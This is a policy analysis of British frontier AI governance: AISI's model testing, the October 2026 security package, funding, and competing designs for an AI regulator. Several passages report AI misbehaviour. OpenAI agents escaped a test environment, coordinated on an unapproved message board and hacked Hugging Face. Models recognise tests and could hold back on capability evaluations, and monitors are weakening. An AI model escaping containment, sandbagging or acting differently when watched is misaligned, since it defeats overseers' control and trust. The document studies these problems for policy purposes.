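AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, whom ministers recruited outside the usual civil service routes. By December 2025 it had tested over 30 frontier models. In October 2026 its staff were testing the newest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, after ministers negotiated with the companies and the US government to settle a dispute over early access.

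Funding has grown since Rishi Sunak's government gave the original taskforce £100 million in 2023. The 2026 Budget added £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury did not give a new total for AISI, so it is unclear how much the institute will spend each year.

More of that work will now be international. On the day of Narayan's speech, AISI published a list of technical priorities to address gaps in how developers train and evaluate frontier models (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*). Burnham has since offered AISI's expertise to other countries, and the Prime Minister's Office said the institute would publish proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami.

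### What AISI found in 2026

In April AISI tested the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had kept from general release because of its cyber skills. Some of the tests were short challenges in which the model had to exploit a weakness to find a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of the expert-level challenges. A year earlier, no model could complete any at that level.

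The other part was a simulated attack on a company's network. It had 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to complete takeover, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

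By a standard statistical method, three successes in only ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 11 to 60 per cent. The exact rate hardly matters to a defender, because an attacker can keep trying. A more serious limit is that the practice network had no security team watching it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The result therefore shows that AI can take over a poorly defended network by itself, but not that the model could do the same to a bank.

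OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was also one of the strongest models AISI had tested on cyber tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* explained why a second strong result matters: if hacking skill comes from general improvements in reasoning and coding, it will keep rising even when developers aren't trying to build a hacking tool. This is a problem for Narayan's preference for laws about specific harms. Parliament can ban a model that someone deliberately optimised for abuse images, but a general model can become good at hacking without anyone intending it.

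A second evaluation measured how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones. AI Security Institute (AISI) researchers gave both kinds of model the same cyber tests, then looked for the closed model that performed most like the best open one. The best open model, GLM-5.2, came out in June 2026. On short tasks it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks it was closer to Claude Opus 4.5, released seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

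This is probably the best evidence for the government's emphasis on defence. Whatever safeguards a company puts on its closed model, people may be able to download an open model with similar hacking skills about half a year later and remove its safeguards. If the gap stayed the same, an open model matching Mythos Preview would have arrived between August and November 2026. A British law on closed models could not prevent that, although half a year is long enough to fix a lot of software. The estimate covers only cyber skills and relies on a few models, so it can't be assumed to hold for biology.

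AISI also studies how AI affects ordinary users. AISI staff and academic colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk to 19 language models about political issues, in a study that *Science* published in December 2025. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A commercial developer would have had little reason to fund and publish a study on that scale, which supports Narayan's claim that the state should find things out for itself.

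### When a model recognises a test

Some models can now detect, or at least suspect, that they are being tested. Developers and the AI Security Institute (AISI) also rely on "monitors", often a second AI system that checks an agent's actions and written reasoning for signs of trouble. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concluded from pre-release testing that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

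When a model can recognise that it is being tested, some results become less reliable than others. Suppose a model refuses to deceive its user in 100 test conversations. If it suspected a test each time, it might have refused only for that reason, so the refusals reveal little about how it behaves elsewhere. A failure is still informative, because the model misbehaved even though it suspected someone was watching. A high score on a hacking test is also fairly reliable, since a model can't take over a network without the ability to do so, but a low score is less reassuring because a model could in principle hold back.

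So AISI is better placed to show that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. Ministers who want to reassure the public need evidence of safety, and more money for the same tests won't necessarily produce it.

### The October 2026 package

The measures Narayan announced on 12 October put the "harden and build" part of his argument into practice. The largest completed measure was a pair of pilots in which officials used frontier AI to look for weaknesses in the government's own software. They found and dealt with 1,352 vulnerabilities across 548 code repositories (stores of a program's source code) in 18 departments.

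The Government Cyber Coordination Centre ran the first pilot with specialists from AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre. Teams from nine government organisations met weekly for a month and scanned code that the government had already made public. They made 407 findings and spent £13,000 on AI use, according to the Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*. That is about £32 a finding, excluding staff time, which was surely the larger cost.

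One finding involved an old automated process in the code for an important digital service, which read comments from the public. A stranger could have posted a specially worded comment to make the government's system run commands of their choosing, and perhaps then stolen passwords and altered the code. Officials fixed this and every other critical weakness, and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the flaws.

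Some of the 407 findings were problems that departments already knew about and had guarded against by other means. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) referred to "potential" vulnerabilities, a word Narayan did not use in the statement to Parliament. The count of 1,352 does not show how many were serious.

The teams' lessons about method may matter more than the count. One team passed each possible flaw through six AI agents in turn, each checking the work of the one before, and then had a person verify the result. Another ran conventional scanning software first, then used AI to work out how an attacker might combine several small flaws. The centre concluded that a good process mattered more than which leading model a team used, and that the AI flagged possible flaws much faster than people could check them. Departments therefore need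 enough skilled staff to sort the AI's findings and repair the flaws, even if they buy a better model.

Attackers can also exploit a badly configured server, even when the software on it has no flaws. The AI Security Institute's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for such mistakes in its own cloud systems. Narayan has promised to extend the wider programme to the government's highest-risk systems. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes him as saying in the speech that a separate monitoring service had already cut the time departments take to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight.

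The rest of the package consisted mostly of plans. AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport are working out how the government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm. Officials expect such an incident to spread faster and further than the emergencies they normally prepare for. The government would have to find out what the agent had done, contain it and help the victims, perhaps while it was still running on a foreign company's computers.

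Ministers also said they would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to get companies to report near misses as well as serious incidents. Carla Baker, who runs UK policy at the security company Palo Alto Networks, told Muncaster that the value of such reporting would depend on which organisations the rules covered and how they defined an incident. She also argued for monitoring agents as they work, noting that it took months for anyone to detect and disclose what an OpenAI agent had done in Australia's Medicare portal. Her company sells security software and stands to gain from such monitoring, but she is right that organisations can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

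The last part of the package was research on verification, which means checking a developer's claims without having to trust the developer. For example, a company might say that it had kept a training run below an agreed size. Special hardware in its data centre could record how much computing took place, in a form the company couldn't alter, for an inspector to check. Narayan wants to use British experience in chip design for this. Verification matters most for the Manchester Compact, because countries are unlikely to limit their own AI companies if they can't tell whether others are doing the same. In October the government had no working system to show and no details of its support for the research.

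### The money in the 2026 Budget

The Treasury set out the main security spending on 24 October, a few days before the Budget.

| Programme | New money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | A laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats (£100 million), plus disease surveillance and medical countermeasures (£65 million) |
| AISI | £120 million | Testing, research and technical standards |
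| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | AI tools that look for weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | AI agents for cyber defence, including a £25 million fund for British innovators |

These four programmes total £415 million, of which AISI gets a little under 30 per cent. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) put the whole pre-Budget package at about £600 million, while Downing Street later gave a figure of £500 million, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. The totals probably differ because they include different programmes. By any of these counts, most of the money goes to defence, as one would expect from a minister who calls testing insufficient.

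The biosecurity laboratory will also receive up to £200 million in credits to use models from OpenAI and Anthropic. At face value, the credits are worth more than the public funding for the whole biosecurity programme. They may be an excellent deal for the laboratory, but they make a British security body dependent on two of the companies whose models AISI tests. Ministers would have to weigh that dependence in any future dispute with either company.

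### The objection that findings bind nobody

Ministers can only ask the developer to act on AISI's findings, however serious they are. In October, Narayan told companies, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". This was a request, as was Burnham's call in November for companies to be transparent.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute explained to Breese why this troubles critics. He said that only the companies developing and deploying the AI agents behind that year's cyberattacks could hold responsibility, because only they could have changed the outcome. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described AISI as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. AISI's access depends on good relations with the companies, so it has a reason to be tactful even when it may need to embarrass them.

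The government replies that AISI already changes what companies do. Narayan told MPs in December 2025 that the institute works with developers to make their products safer. Anthropic, for example, said in September 2025 that testers from AISI and its American counterpart had found a way around its safeguards so serious that it restructured them. Developers have good reason to cooperate, since AISI's experts can find flaws before customers or criminals do.

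Ministers also say they could still legislate. Burnham went further than Narayan on this in his evidence to MPs on 30 November, according to the transcript published by Byrne. He said people in the leading companies had told him that intervention was needed because development was accelerating without guardrails. If so, the companies may object less to binding rules than ministers have feared.

The evidence that companies cooperate is good, but it is limited to problems they could fix while still releasing their products. A much harder test would be a flaw that nobody knew how to fix, in a model that a rival was about to match. Narayan's October statement to Parliament gives no example of a developer abandoning a release on AISI's advice. The new powers proposed for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill might let the government insist on testing such a model. But Reynolds has ruled out compulsory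 outside tests before release, so a developer could still release it before AISI had seen it.

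## The case for legal powers and a regulator of frontier AI

Supporters of a frontier AI law can point out that Labour won the 2024 election on a promise of binding rules for the largest developers. Officials started work on a bill, but that work lapsed in 2026, shortly before a series of incidents persuaded many MPs that Britain needed the law.

### Labour's 2024 promise

MPs pressed for legislation before Labour took office. In August 2023 the Commons science committee warned that Britain could fall behind the European Union and others that were writing AI laws. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, and senior officials replied that AI did not need its own law and that building up regulators mattered more, according to Computer Weekly.

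Labour disagreed, and promised in its manifesto "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". oliritchie quotes this line in arguing that Burnham should now keep the promise. The pledge did not cover the thousands of firms that use AI or build products on other companies' models.

In the July 2024 King's Speech, the government said only that it would seek "appropriate legislation" and named no bill, but drafting began. Press reports cited in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) said the bill would make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. Sixteen companies had made such commitments at a summit in Seoul that May. They agreed to assess their models' risks, set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain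 how they would stay within them, and decide in advance what to do if a model exceeded them. According to the campaign group ControlAI, Peter Kyle, Labour's first technology secretary, said the party would work to make companies' commitments mandatory.

A witness said in evidence published by UK Parliament that the consultation had reportedly been delayed into the new year. The witness also complained that the bill would cover "tomorrow's models, not today's", and feared it would do nothing about systems such as ChatGPT. That complaint was fair at the time, but those future models arrived quickly. If Parliament had passed even that narrow bill in 2025, it would probably have covered Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

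By December 2025, MPs were complaining that no bill would come that session. In Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025), one MP blamed intense lobbying for the defeat of a safety bill in California and predicted the same trouble in the UK. California passed a narrower law in 2025, a year after its governor vetoed the first bill, so safety legislation there was delayed and weakened more than defeated.

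In April 2026 an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before anyone develops AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan's written answer restated the government's preference for regulating the "vast majority" of AI systems at the point of use, although the question was about the small minority.

### Pressure from MPs in 2026

In July the Ada Lovelace Institute called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when it found harm. Its researchers praised AISI's technical work but thought it was too disconnected from regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

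The same month, several OpenAI agents got out of a test environment. They communicated through an unapproved message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Dame Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan about it in September. The committee's letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asked what companies had to report after such an incident and whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were enough.

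On 13 October the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. The MPs then put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, before questioning AISI and government officials. They agreed *Guardrails for growth* four weeks later, which is very quick for such far-reaching proposals.

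### The ten gaps

The committee's case for regulation is partly economic. OECD estimates cited in its report suggest that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth, worth up to £38 billion in extra output annually. The committee argues that Britain will get these gains only if people trust AI enough to use it, and that recent incidents have damaged that trust. This is plausible, but the OECD figures only estimate what adoption might be worth, so they do not show that a frontier AI law would increase adoption.

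The MPs listed ten gaps and described most of them as the lack of a specific remedy, such as "absence of mandatory incident reporting". The gaps fall into three groups: those in finding out what developers have built, in preventing harm before release, and in acting once something has gone wrong.

#### Finding out

The state now depends on companies to let it test their models, and a statutory power of access would end that dependence. To be useful, the power would have to cover versions with the safeguards switched off as well as the one customers see. Ritchie, who wrote the Substack essay, expects voluntary access to get worse as models become more dangerous. At present AISI gives companies a useful free service, and companies can even use the results to advertise how capable a model is. But if AISI warns a company about a danger and the company releases the model anyway, the warning might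 later help a victim prove negligence, so a cautious lawyer could well advise the company not to ask for testing.

Under independent verification, someone other than the developer, such as AISI or a private auditor, would check the developer's safety claims. The committee thinks Britain could export such services. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, as credit rating agencies did before 2008. A law would therefore need to set out who may check the claims and what they are entitled to see.

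Developers would have to report to the authorities any incident in which a model or agent caused serious harm or escaped its controls. Ministers and the committee are closest to agreement on this proposal, since the government is already considering such a duty.

The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 already protects workers who blow the whistle on dangers to health and safety. Workers can use it most easily when they can report to an official body on a prescribed list, usually a regulator, and frontier AI has no regulator. Creating one would put an AI researcher in London in a much better position, though a researcher in San Francisco would still depend mainly on American law.

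#### Preventing

The committee put the gap on harms and acceptable risks first. It wants government, answerable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. Britain has done this for other industries. The Health and Safety Executive, for example, treats a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death as roughly the most that an industrial activity should impose on a member of the public.

Ritchie quotes Elon Musk's estimate of a 20 per cent chance that AI leads to "annihilation" and argues that even 1 per cent would be unconscionably high. A 1 per cent chance spread over ten years is about 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the industrial limit. Musk's figure is a guess, however. Engineers have records of how often boilers and pipelines fail, but nobody has equivalent records for the loss of control of an advanced AI. Without them, ministers could apply the industrial limit to AI but could not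 tell whether a given model met it.

**Internal use, training and containment.** Rules that apply only once a model is released come too late for some dangers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, and companies now use unreleased models to help build the next ones. The committee wants controls before release, including enforceable containment requirements. If AISI's warning about AI-led research is right, the lack of such controls may be the most important of the ten gaps. It is also the hardest for Britain to close, because most of the development happens in American data centres.

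Before releasing a model, a developer would have to show why it was safe enough to release. At the moment, outsiders have to find the danger, usually in a hurry. Britain made a similar change offshore after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. Operators must now produce a "safety case", a written argument with evidence that they have identified and controlled the major hazards. Requiring developers to assemble their own evidence would be milder than the compulsory outside testing that Reynolds has rejected.

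Because nobody can recall an open-weight model, the committee wants stronger safeguards before publication. A developer might, for example, have to test what the model could do with its protections removed, or first offer it through a controlled service for some months. In a 2024 paper, the Blair Institute took a more favourable view of open release, finding its effects positive up to then and calling for strong evidence before any restriction. The committee is more worried about Chinese models, which are cheap and easy to adopt, but a British rule would do little to stop someone downloading one from a foreign website.

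#### Acting

The state would be able to restrict or halt a model's deployment. For a foreign developer, that would mean an order to stop serving British customers. Criminals abroad could still use the model against British targets, but British firms would no longer build products on it. Ministers worry that such powers would discourage companies from offering their models in Britain.

**Liability and redress.** People harmed by an AI system need someone to claim against. The Joint Committee on Human Rights objects that developers pass liability down the supply chain. Parliament could stop them from using contracts to do this. It could also extend the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes producers liable for damage from defective products even if they were not careless. It is doubtful whether the Act covers software supplied on its own.

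### A duty to prevent harm

The MPs' list of ten gaps can cover only the problems they thought of. They also propose a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. This is one of five approaches that they think may have to work together, along with targeted rules for known risks, a framework of digital rights, criminal offences for misusing models, and an international convention.

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 shows how a general duty can work. It requires employers to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". Because Parliament did not tie the duty to a list of machines, it applied to industrial robots when they came into use, and no new Act was needed. If a prosecutor shows that an employer exposed workers to a risk, the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

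If Parliament put a similar general duty on AI developers, the regulator could question them about harms that rules on hacking or bioweapons would not cover. For example, if a popular chatbot began encouraging some lonely users to stop taking their medication, the regulator could ask what the company knew, what tests it had run and why it had not fixed the problem.

The duty would be weakest against the most extreme risk. Employers can look up how to guard a circular saw, but, as AISI's directors warned, there is no equivalent manual for controlling an advanced model. A developer could argue that it had done everything reasonably practicable and still release a model it could not control. Parliament would have to decide whether to accept that argument as a defence or to expect the developer not to build the model.

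### One model under two systems

The table compares what would happen to Heron, a hypothetical new closed model trained by a Californian company, under today's arrangements and under a law that closed all ten gaps.

| Stage | Today | With the ten gaps closed |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The company decides what to tell AISI. | The company follows rules on training and containment, and checks Heron against official risk limits. |
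| Internal use | Heron helps to write code for its successor. One agent escapes a test and breaks into a website. The company may keep quiet. | The company must report the escape. An engineer who thinks the report is misleading can go safely to the regulator. |
| Testing | The company offers AISI two weeks. AISI finds that Heron can take over a poorly defended network. | Testers have a legal right to the model. An independent expert also checks the company's own safety claims. |
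| Release decision | The company fixes part of the problem and launches on schedule, because a rival is about to launch too. | The company must submit evidence that Heron is safe enough. The regulator can delay the British launch or limit it to certain customers. |
| After release | Criminals use Heron to attack a hospital. The hospital struggles to find out what the developer knew. | The regulator can restrict Heron while it investigates. The hospital has a clearer claim against the developer. |

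The law makes the biggest difference at the release decision, because the rival would face the same rules and neither company could gain an advantage in Britain by skipping the tests. At the earlier stages, the law depends heavily on the company's cooperation. A British regulator could not raid a laboratory in California. It could keep Heron off the British market until the company answered its questions, but that would put real pressure on the company only if it cared enough about British customers. The hospital would also still be at risk from an attacker who used Heron from abroad.

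Closing the gaps would also delay access to new models. If AISI needed eight weeks to test each model and developers released one every few months, British users would spend much of the year a version behind. Security teams would have to wait too, so a sensible law would let them use a model for defence while the regulator decided whether to approve it for general release.

### Three designs for an institution

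Someone would have to exercise these powers. Three designs have had most of the attention, and they respond to rather different problems.

Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, propose a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI development. They work at, or wrote for, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Under a principles-based approach, the law sets the results companies must achieve and leaves them some choice of method. In a later Substack essay, Ritchie specifies that the regulator would enforce commitments most frontier companies have already accepted, including testing before release.

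Ritchie thinks this could reduce the total burden of regulation. If Britain wants models to resist "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, it can ask a few developers to fix the weakness once, much as carmakers fit seatbelts in the factory. Otherwise it can ask thousands of businesses further down the supply chain, which have neither the access nor the skill to fix it. But the total burden would fall only if existing regulators then dropped their own overlapping demands, which they seldom do voluntarily.

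For its 2024 paper, the Blair Institute brought together people from industry, universities and civil society, who wanted AISI to become independent by law but remain a technical body with no power to regulate. AISI would develop tests, promote international standards and help outside assessors, while companies remained responsible for proving their systems safe. The group cited the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body set up in 2018, as a warning. It was meant to become independent but never did, which they thought had made it less effective.

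Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, has proposed the broadest scheme. His private member's bill, introduced in 2023, passed the Lords but fell at the 2024 election, and he reintroduced it in 2025. *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (Holmes, 2026) describes an AI Authority that would coordinate existing regulators, look for gaps between them and monitor risks across the economy. The bill would also put principles such as safety, fairness and transparency into law.

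| | Frontier regulator (Ritchie and colleagues) | Statutory AISI (Tony Blair Institute) | AI Authority (Holmes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The most advanced models and their developers | The science of testing frontier models | AI in every sector |
| Powers | Enforces safety requirements, including tests before release | Tests, advises and sets technical standards, but gives no orders | Coordinates and reviews, with enforcement left mostly to other regulators and later rules |
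| Independence | Separate from AISI, with limits on what the two can share | Independent of ministers and of any regulator | A statutory body that ministers would create through regulations |
| Funding | Could charge developers a levy, as the Financial Conduct Authority charges banks | Public money with published accounts, perhaps with contributions from industry | Left to later regulations, which could include fees |

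The Blair Institute's paper covers funding in the most detail. It compares the £10 million that ministers had given existing regulators with the £400 million for AISI up to the end of the decade. A levy on developers would spare taxpayers the cost, but a regulator that drew most of its income from four or five companies would have to be careful about upsetting any of them. Parliament could fix the levy by law so that no company could bargain over it.

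The proposals differ most over AISI's role. ControlAI would make it the regulator, and says the government has already promised to move it from an advisory to a statutory role. But a statutory body need not have the power to give orders, and AISI would not have it under the Blair Institute's proposal. The institute's contributors feared that companies would stop trusting AISI if it could punish them. To address this concern, Ritchie proposes a firewall between AISI and the regulator, and points out that AISI already keeps companies' secrets from existing regulators such as Ofcom.

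If a wall between AISI and the regulator stopped AISI from reporting that a model could help someone make a pathogen, Britain would again have the gap between finding a risk and preventing it that the Ada Lovelace Institute complained about. The obvious answer is an exception for severe dangers. Some companies would then be more guarded, knowing that their worst results could reach the regulator. This seems acceptable, because a legal right of access would matter most in those cases.

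A regulator's independence from industry matters as much as its independence from ministers. In the same letter to Narayan, Onwurah asked how Matt Clifford could continue to chair ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, after accepting a global lobbying role at Anthropic. She called holding both roles a clear conflict of interest. Few people understand frontier AI well enough to regulate it, and many of them work or will work for the companies that develop it. Any new body would therefore need strict rules about outside jobs and how soon its staff could join a developer.

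Of the three, only a frontier regulator would close most of the committee's ten gaps. Holmes's authority could identify that nobody had the power to stop a dangerous model, but it would have to ask Parliament to create that power. The Blair Institute's contributors accepted that a new regulator might eventually be necessary, but disagreed about whether to create it soon or give ministers interim powers first.

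### Whether the science is ready for a law

Opponents can reasonably say that Parliament would be putting numbers into law that nobody understands. Rough (2026), in the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety*, calls AI safety an emerging concept and notes continuing disagreement over what the risks are, how likely they are and how to reduce them. A law that set the wrong pass mark could keep a useful model out of Britain, or let a dangerous one through with what looked like official approval.

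The difficulty starts with deciding which companies the law covers. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common rule of thumb for estimating the total is:

training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, needs about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ calculations, so the EU's presumption applies. If better methods halved the computing needed for the same ability each year, then three years later a company could build an equally capable model with 1.5 × 10²⁴ calculations. That is well below the threshold, which would therefore no longer cover models with the abilities that worried Parliament.

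This is a good argument against putting the figure in an Act, but a much weaker one against having an Act at all. The Blair Institute's paper recommended that Parliament set the aims and leave thresholds, test methods and reporting formats to expert bodies that can revise them. The EU similarly allows the European Commission to change its computing threshold. Parliament could also define the companies by what they spend on developing AI, which is easier to measure than a model's abilities and closer to Labour's "handful of companies". Delegation allows thresholds to be changed quickly, but bad changes could also get through with less scrutiny from MPs.

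Several of the committee's remedies don't need a mature test. An official can demand access to a model without knowing what the tests will find. A company can report that its agent hacked someone without calculating the probability of a catastrophe, and an engineer can report a cover-up. These measures would produce much of the evidence that ministers say they need before they legislate further, so it is somewhat circular to wait for the science to mature before requiring companies to share the data.

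The objection applies more strongly to requiring proof of safety before release, because AISI's tests are better at revealing a dangerous ability than at ruling one out. For now, a power to stop a model after finding a specific danger would have a stronger scientific basis than certifying a model as safe. A regulator could still ask for a developer's evidence before release, provided that it did not treat complete documentation as a guarantee of safety.

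Part of the 2024 case for caution was the judgment in the Blair Institute's paper that the cyber and biological risks from frontier AI were low and did not justify restrictive regulation at that time. AISI's results for Mythos Preview show that this judgment is now out of date, at least on cyber risk.

### Where the parties stand

The split within Labour follows office more than ideology. Byrne and Onwurah, who have pressed ministers hardest, are both Labour committee chairs, while Labour ministers have distanced themselves from the manifesto pledge. Three of Burnham's four principles for an international agreement (human control, openness about risks and independent checks) overlap with the gaps the committee identified, and Byrne told him that they echoed the report. But Burnham wants other countries to agree first.

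By the time they left office, the Conservatives accepted that binding rules would eventually be necessary. Holmes wants a broad law now. In his Lords debate in June 2026, another peer preferred a short Act requiring existing regulators to apply a set of principles, and warned against spending seven years on it, according to Parallel Parliament. The committee that produced *Guardrails for growth* includes seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats, though its conclusions do not commit any party.

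Reform UK has concentrated on sovereignty. After Anthropic and the US government decided who could use the company's Mythos and Fable models, the Reform MP Danny Kruger said Britain was "irrelevant to the big decisions about AI". That is an argument for more national control, which could equally mean a regulator or British-built models. According to Ritchie, the Greens want to stand up to big technology companies more aggressively. Ritchie supports Labour and is trying to persuade it to act, so these descriptions of both parties come from a rival.

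Voters seem to want regulation more than any of them do. Ritchie cites a poll in which 89 per cent of the public wanted an independent AI regulator, and another from 2026 in which 85 per cent wanted stronger laws. Even among the 16 per cent who were most hopeful about AI, 79 per cent agreed. Support that broad should make a bill easier to pass, but respondents could favour stronger laws without considering whether they would accept waiting two months for a new model that their American competitors already had.

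## The case for strengthening existing regulators

Some people would start by strengthening the bodies that already oversee lenders, doctors and broadcasters. A frontier regulator would supervise a handful of developers, but most people whom AI harms will never deal with those companies. The harm will come when they apply for a loan, send a CV to an employer or ask an app about a rash. Existing regulators know their industries and have legal powers over them, so more money, more technical staff and a few extra powers could improve protection fairly quickly.

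### Regulating AI where people use it

Knowledge of a field matters because the same error rate can be acceptable in one setting and intolerable in another. A tool that wrongly sends one patient in ten for a second scan may be worth using if it also catches cancers that doctors miss, but one that wrongly stops one benefit claim in ten would leave many families short of food. An AI specialist can measure both error rates, but only someone who knows hospitals or benefits can judge whether they are acceptable. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a witness made a similar case for using the legal profession's own expertise, but warned that separate rules for each sector could lead to fragmentation.

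Lord Harper, a Conservative peer who served in the government that chose the sector-by-sector approach, still supports it. In the June 2026 Lords debate, he wanted existing regulators to adopt a set of principles and balance them against their duties on growth and innovation. He opposed a single AI regulator, as Parallel Parliament records.

Ofcom, the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, now formally the Information Commission) made their own case to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, told them that nobody would dream of leaving medicines without their own regulator. Andrew Breeze, Ofcom's director for online safety technology policy, thought the need for a dedicated AI regulator depended on whether AI was more like a medicine or electricity. Governments typically leave the regulation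 of a general-purpose technology such as electricity to the sectors where its effects are most acute.

Both comparisons are partly right. A frontier model resembles a medicine because its maker knows the most about it and can test it before sale. But a model has thousands of uses, compared with a medicine's few approved ones, so sector regulators would still have plenty of work even with an excellent approval system for models.

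Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reported that at least 13 British regulators have a remit relating to AI, and that the three regulators that gave evidence preferred a coordinating body to a "super-regulator". Their preference is unsurprising, since a super-regulator might take over some of their work. None of the three can approve or refuse a new AI product before launch. Companies must consult the ICO about some high-risk uses of personal data, but it has no veto.

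### Present harms and future risks

Some supporters of this approach also think that extreme risks get too much attention. Kevin Fong, a doctor and broadcaster, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in October 2025 that people get "a little distracted" by artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could match people at most mental tasks. He worried more about chatbots that can pass for a person. An American eating disorders charity's chatbot had told patients about restricting calories and measuring their body fat with callipers. Tests for hacking skill or help with bioweapons would not have caught this, and the chatbot did not need to be especially advanced to do harm.

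There is some evidence that work on one kind of risk can displace work on another. Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the same hearing that when ministers narrowed AISI's focus from safety to security, they dropped algorithmic bias from its stated agenda. AISI, Britain's largest team of AI testers, therefore no longer had an explicit brief to study bias, one of the best-documented harms of AI.

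Peers on the Lords Communications and Digital Committee argued in 2024 that a narrow focus on AI safety could make Britain fall behind, according to Tech Monitor. Their main concern was lost innovation, so they would not necessarily support putting the same effort into tougher action against biased lenders.

The best reply is the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's point that some dangers arise before any bank or hospital has bought the AI system. No British sector had deployed the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, so most sector regulators would have had no company to question.

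People can be concerned about both the current uses of AI and the risk of losing control of it. The human rights committee's September report dealt largely with current uses, such as profiling prisoners and flagging workers for discipline. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee also recommended prohibiting very powerful systems that could evade human control. The two concerns conflict mostly over money, skilled staff and ministers' time.

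### What the regulators can do

Regulators count their AI staff differently, and of the four below only Ofcom has given a clear figure. Their legal powers are easier to compare.

| Regulator | Technical capacity | Powers to find things out | Main sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Around 100 technology experts and around 60 in AI and machine learning | Can demand information and fine a company that ignores the request | Fines of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; court orders to block a service |
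| ICO | Roughly 1,000 staff for all its work across the economy | Can demand information and carry out audits; a 2025 Act adds powers to compel witnesses and order technical reports at the company's expense | Fines of up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | A data and technology team that doubled in four years | Can demand documents and order an expert review at the firm's expense | Unlimited fines; withdrawal of permission to trade |
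| Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | Its own unit of data scientists and engineers | Can demand documents and data | Fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover |

Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 in September for having no age checks, and another £30,000 for failing to answer a legally binding request for information. AISI could not impose even a small fine like the second on a developer that ignored its questions.

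#### Ofcom and Grok

Ofcom's most prominent AI case shows how slowly its powers can work. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X, Elon Musk's social network, after reports that people were using the Grok chatbot to create and share sexualised images of real people, including children. By mid-October Ofcom was deciding whether X had broken the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

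Ofcom's investigation found that some users who had not verified their age could still see pornography on X, and the company then changed its systems to stop this. Reuters had also found that Grok would make sexualised images of people even when told that they had not consented. After nine months, Ofcom had still not decided the main question in its investigation.

Breeze told the human rights committee that Ofcom regulates about 150,000 services, or roughly 2,500 for each of its AI specialists. Large companies often have offices and staff in Britain and good reasons to avoid conflict with the regulator, but small foreign sites may have neither. Ofcom can ask a court to order internet providers to restrict access to such sites, though in February it had not yet tested this power.

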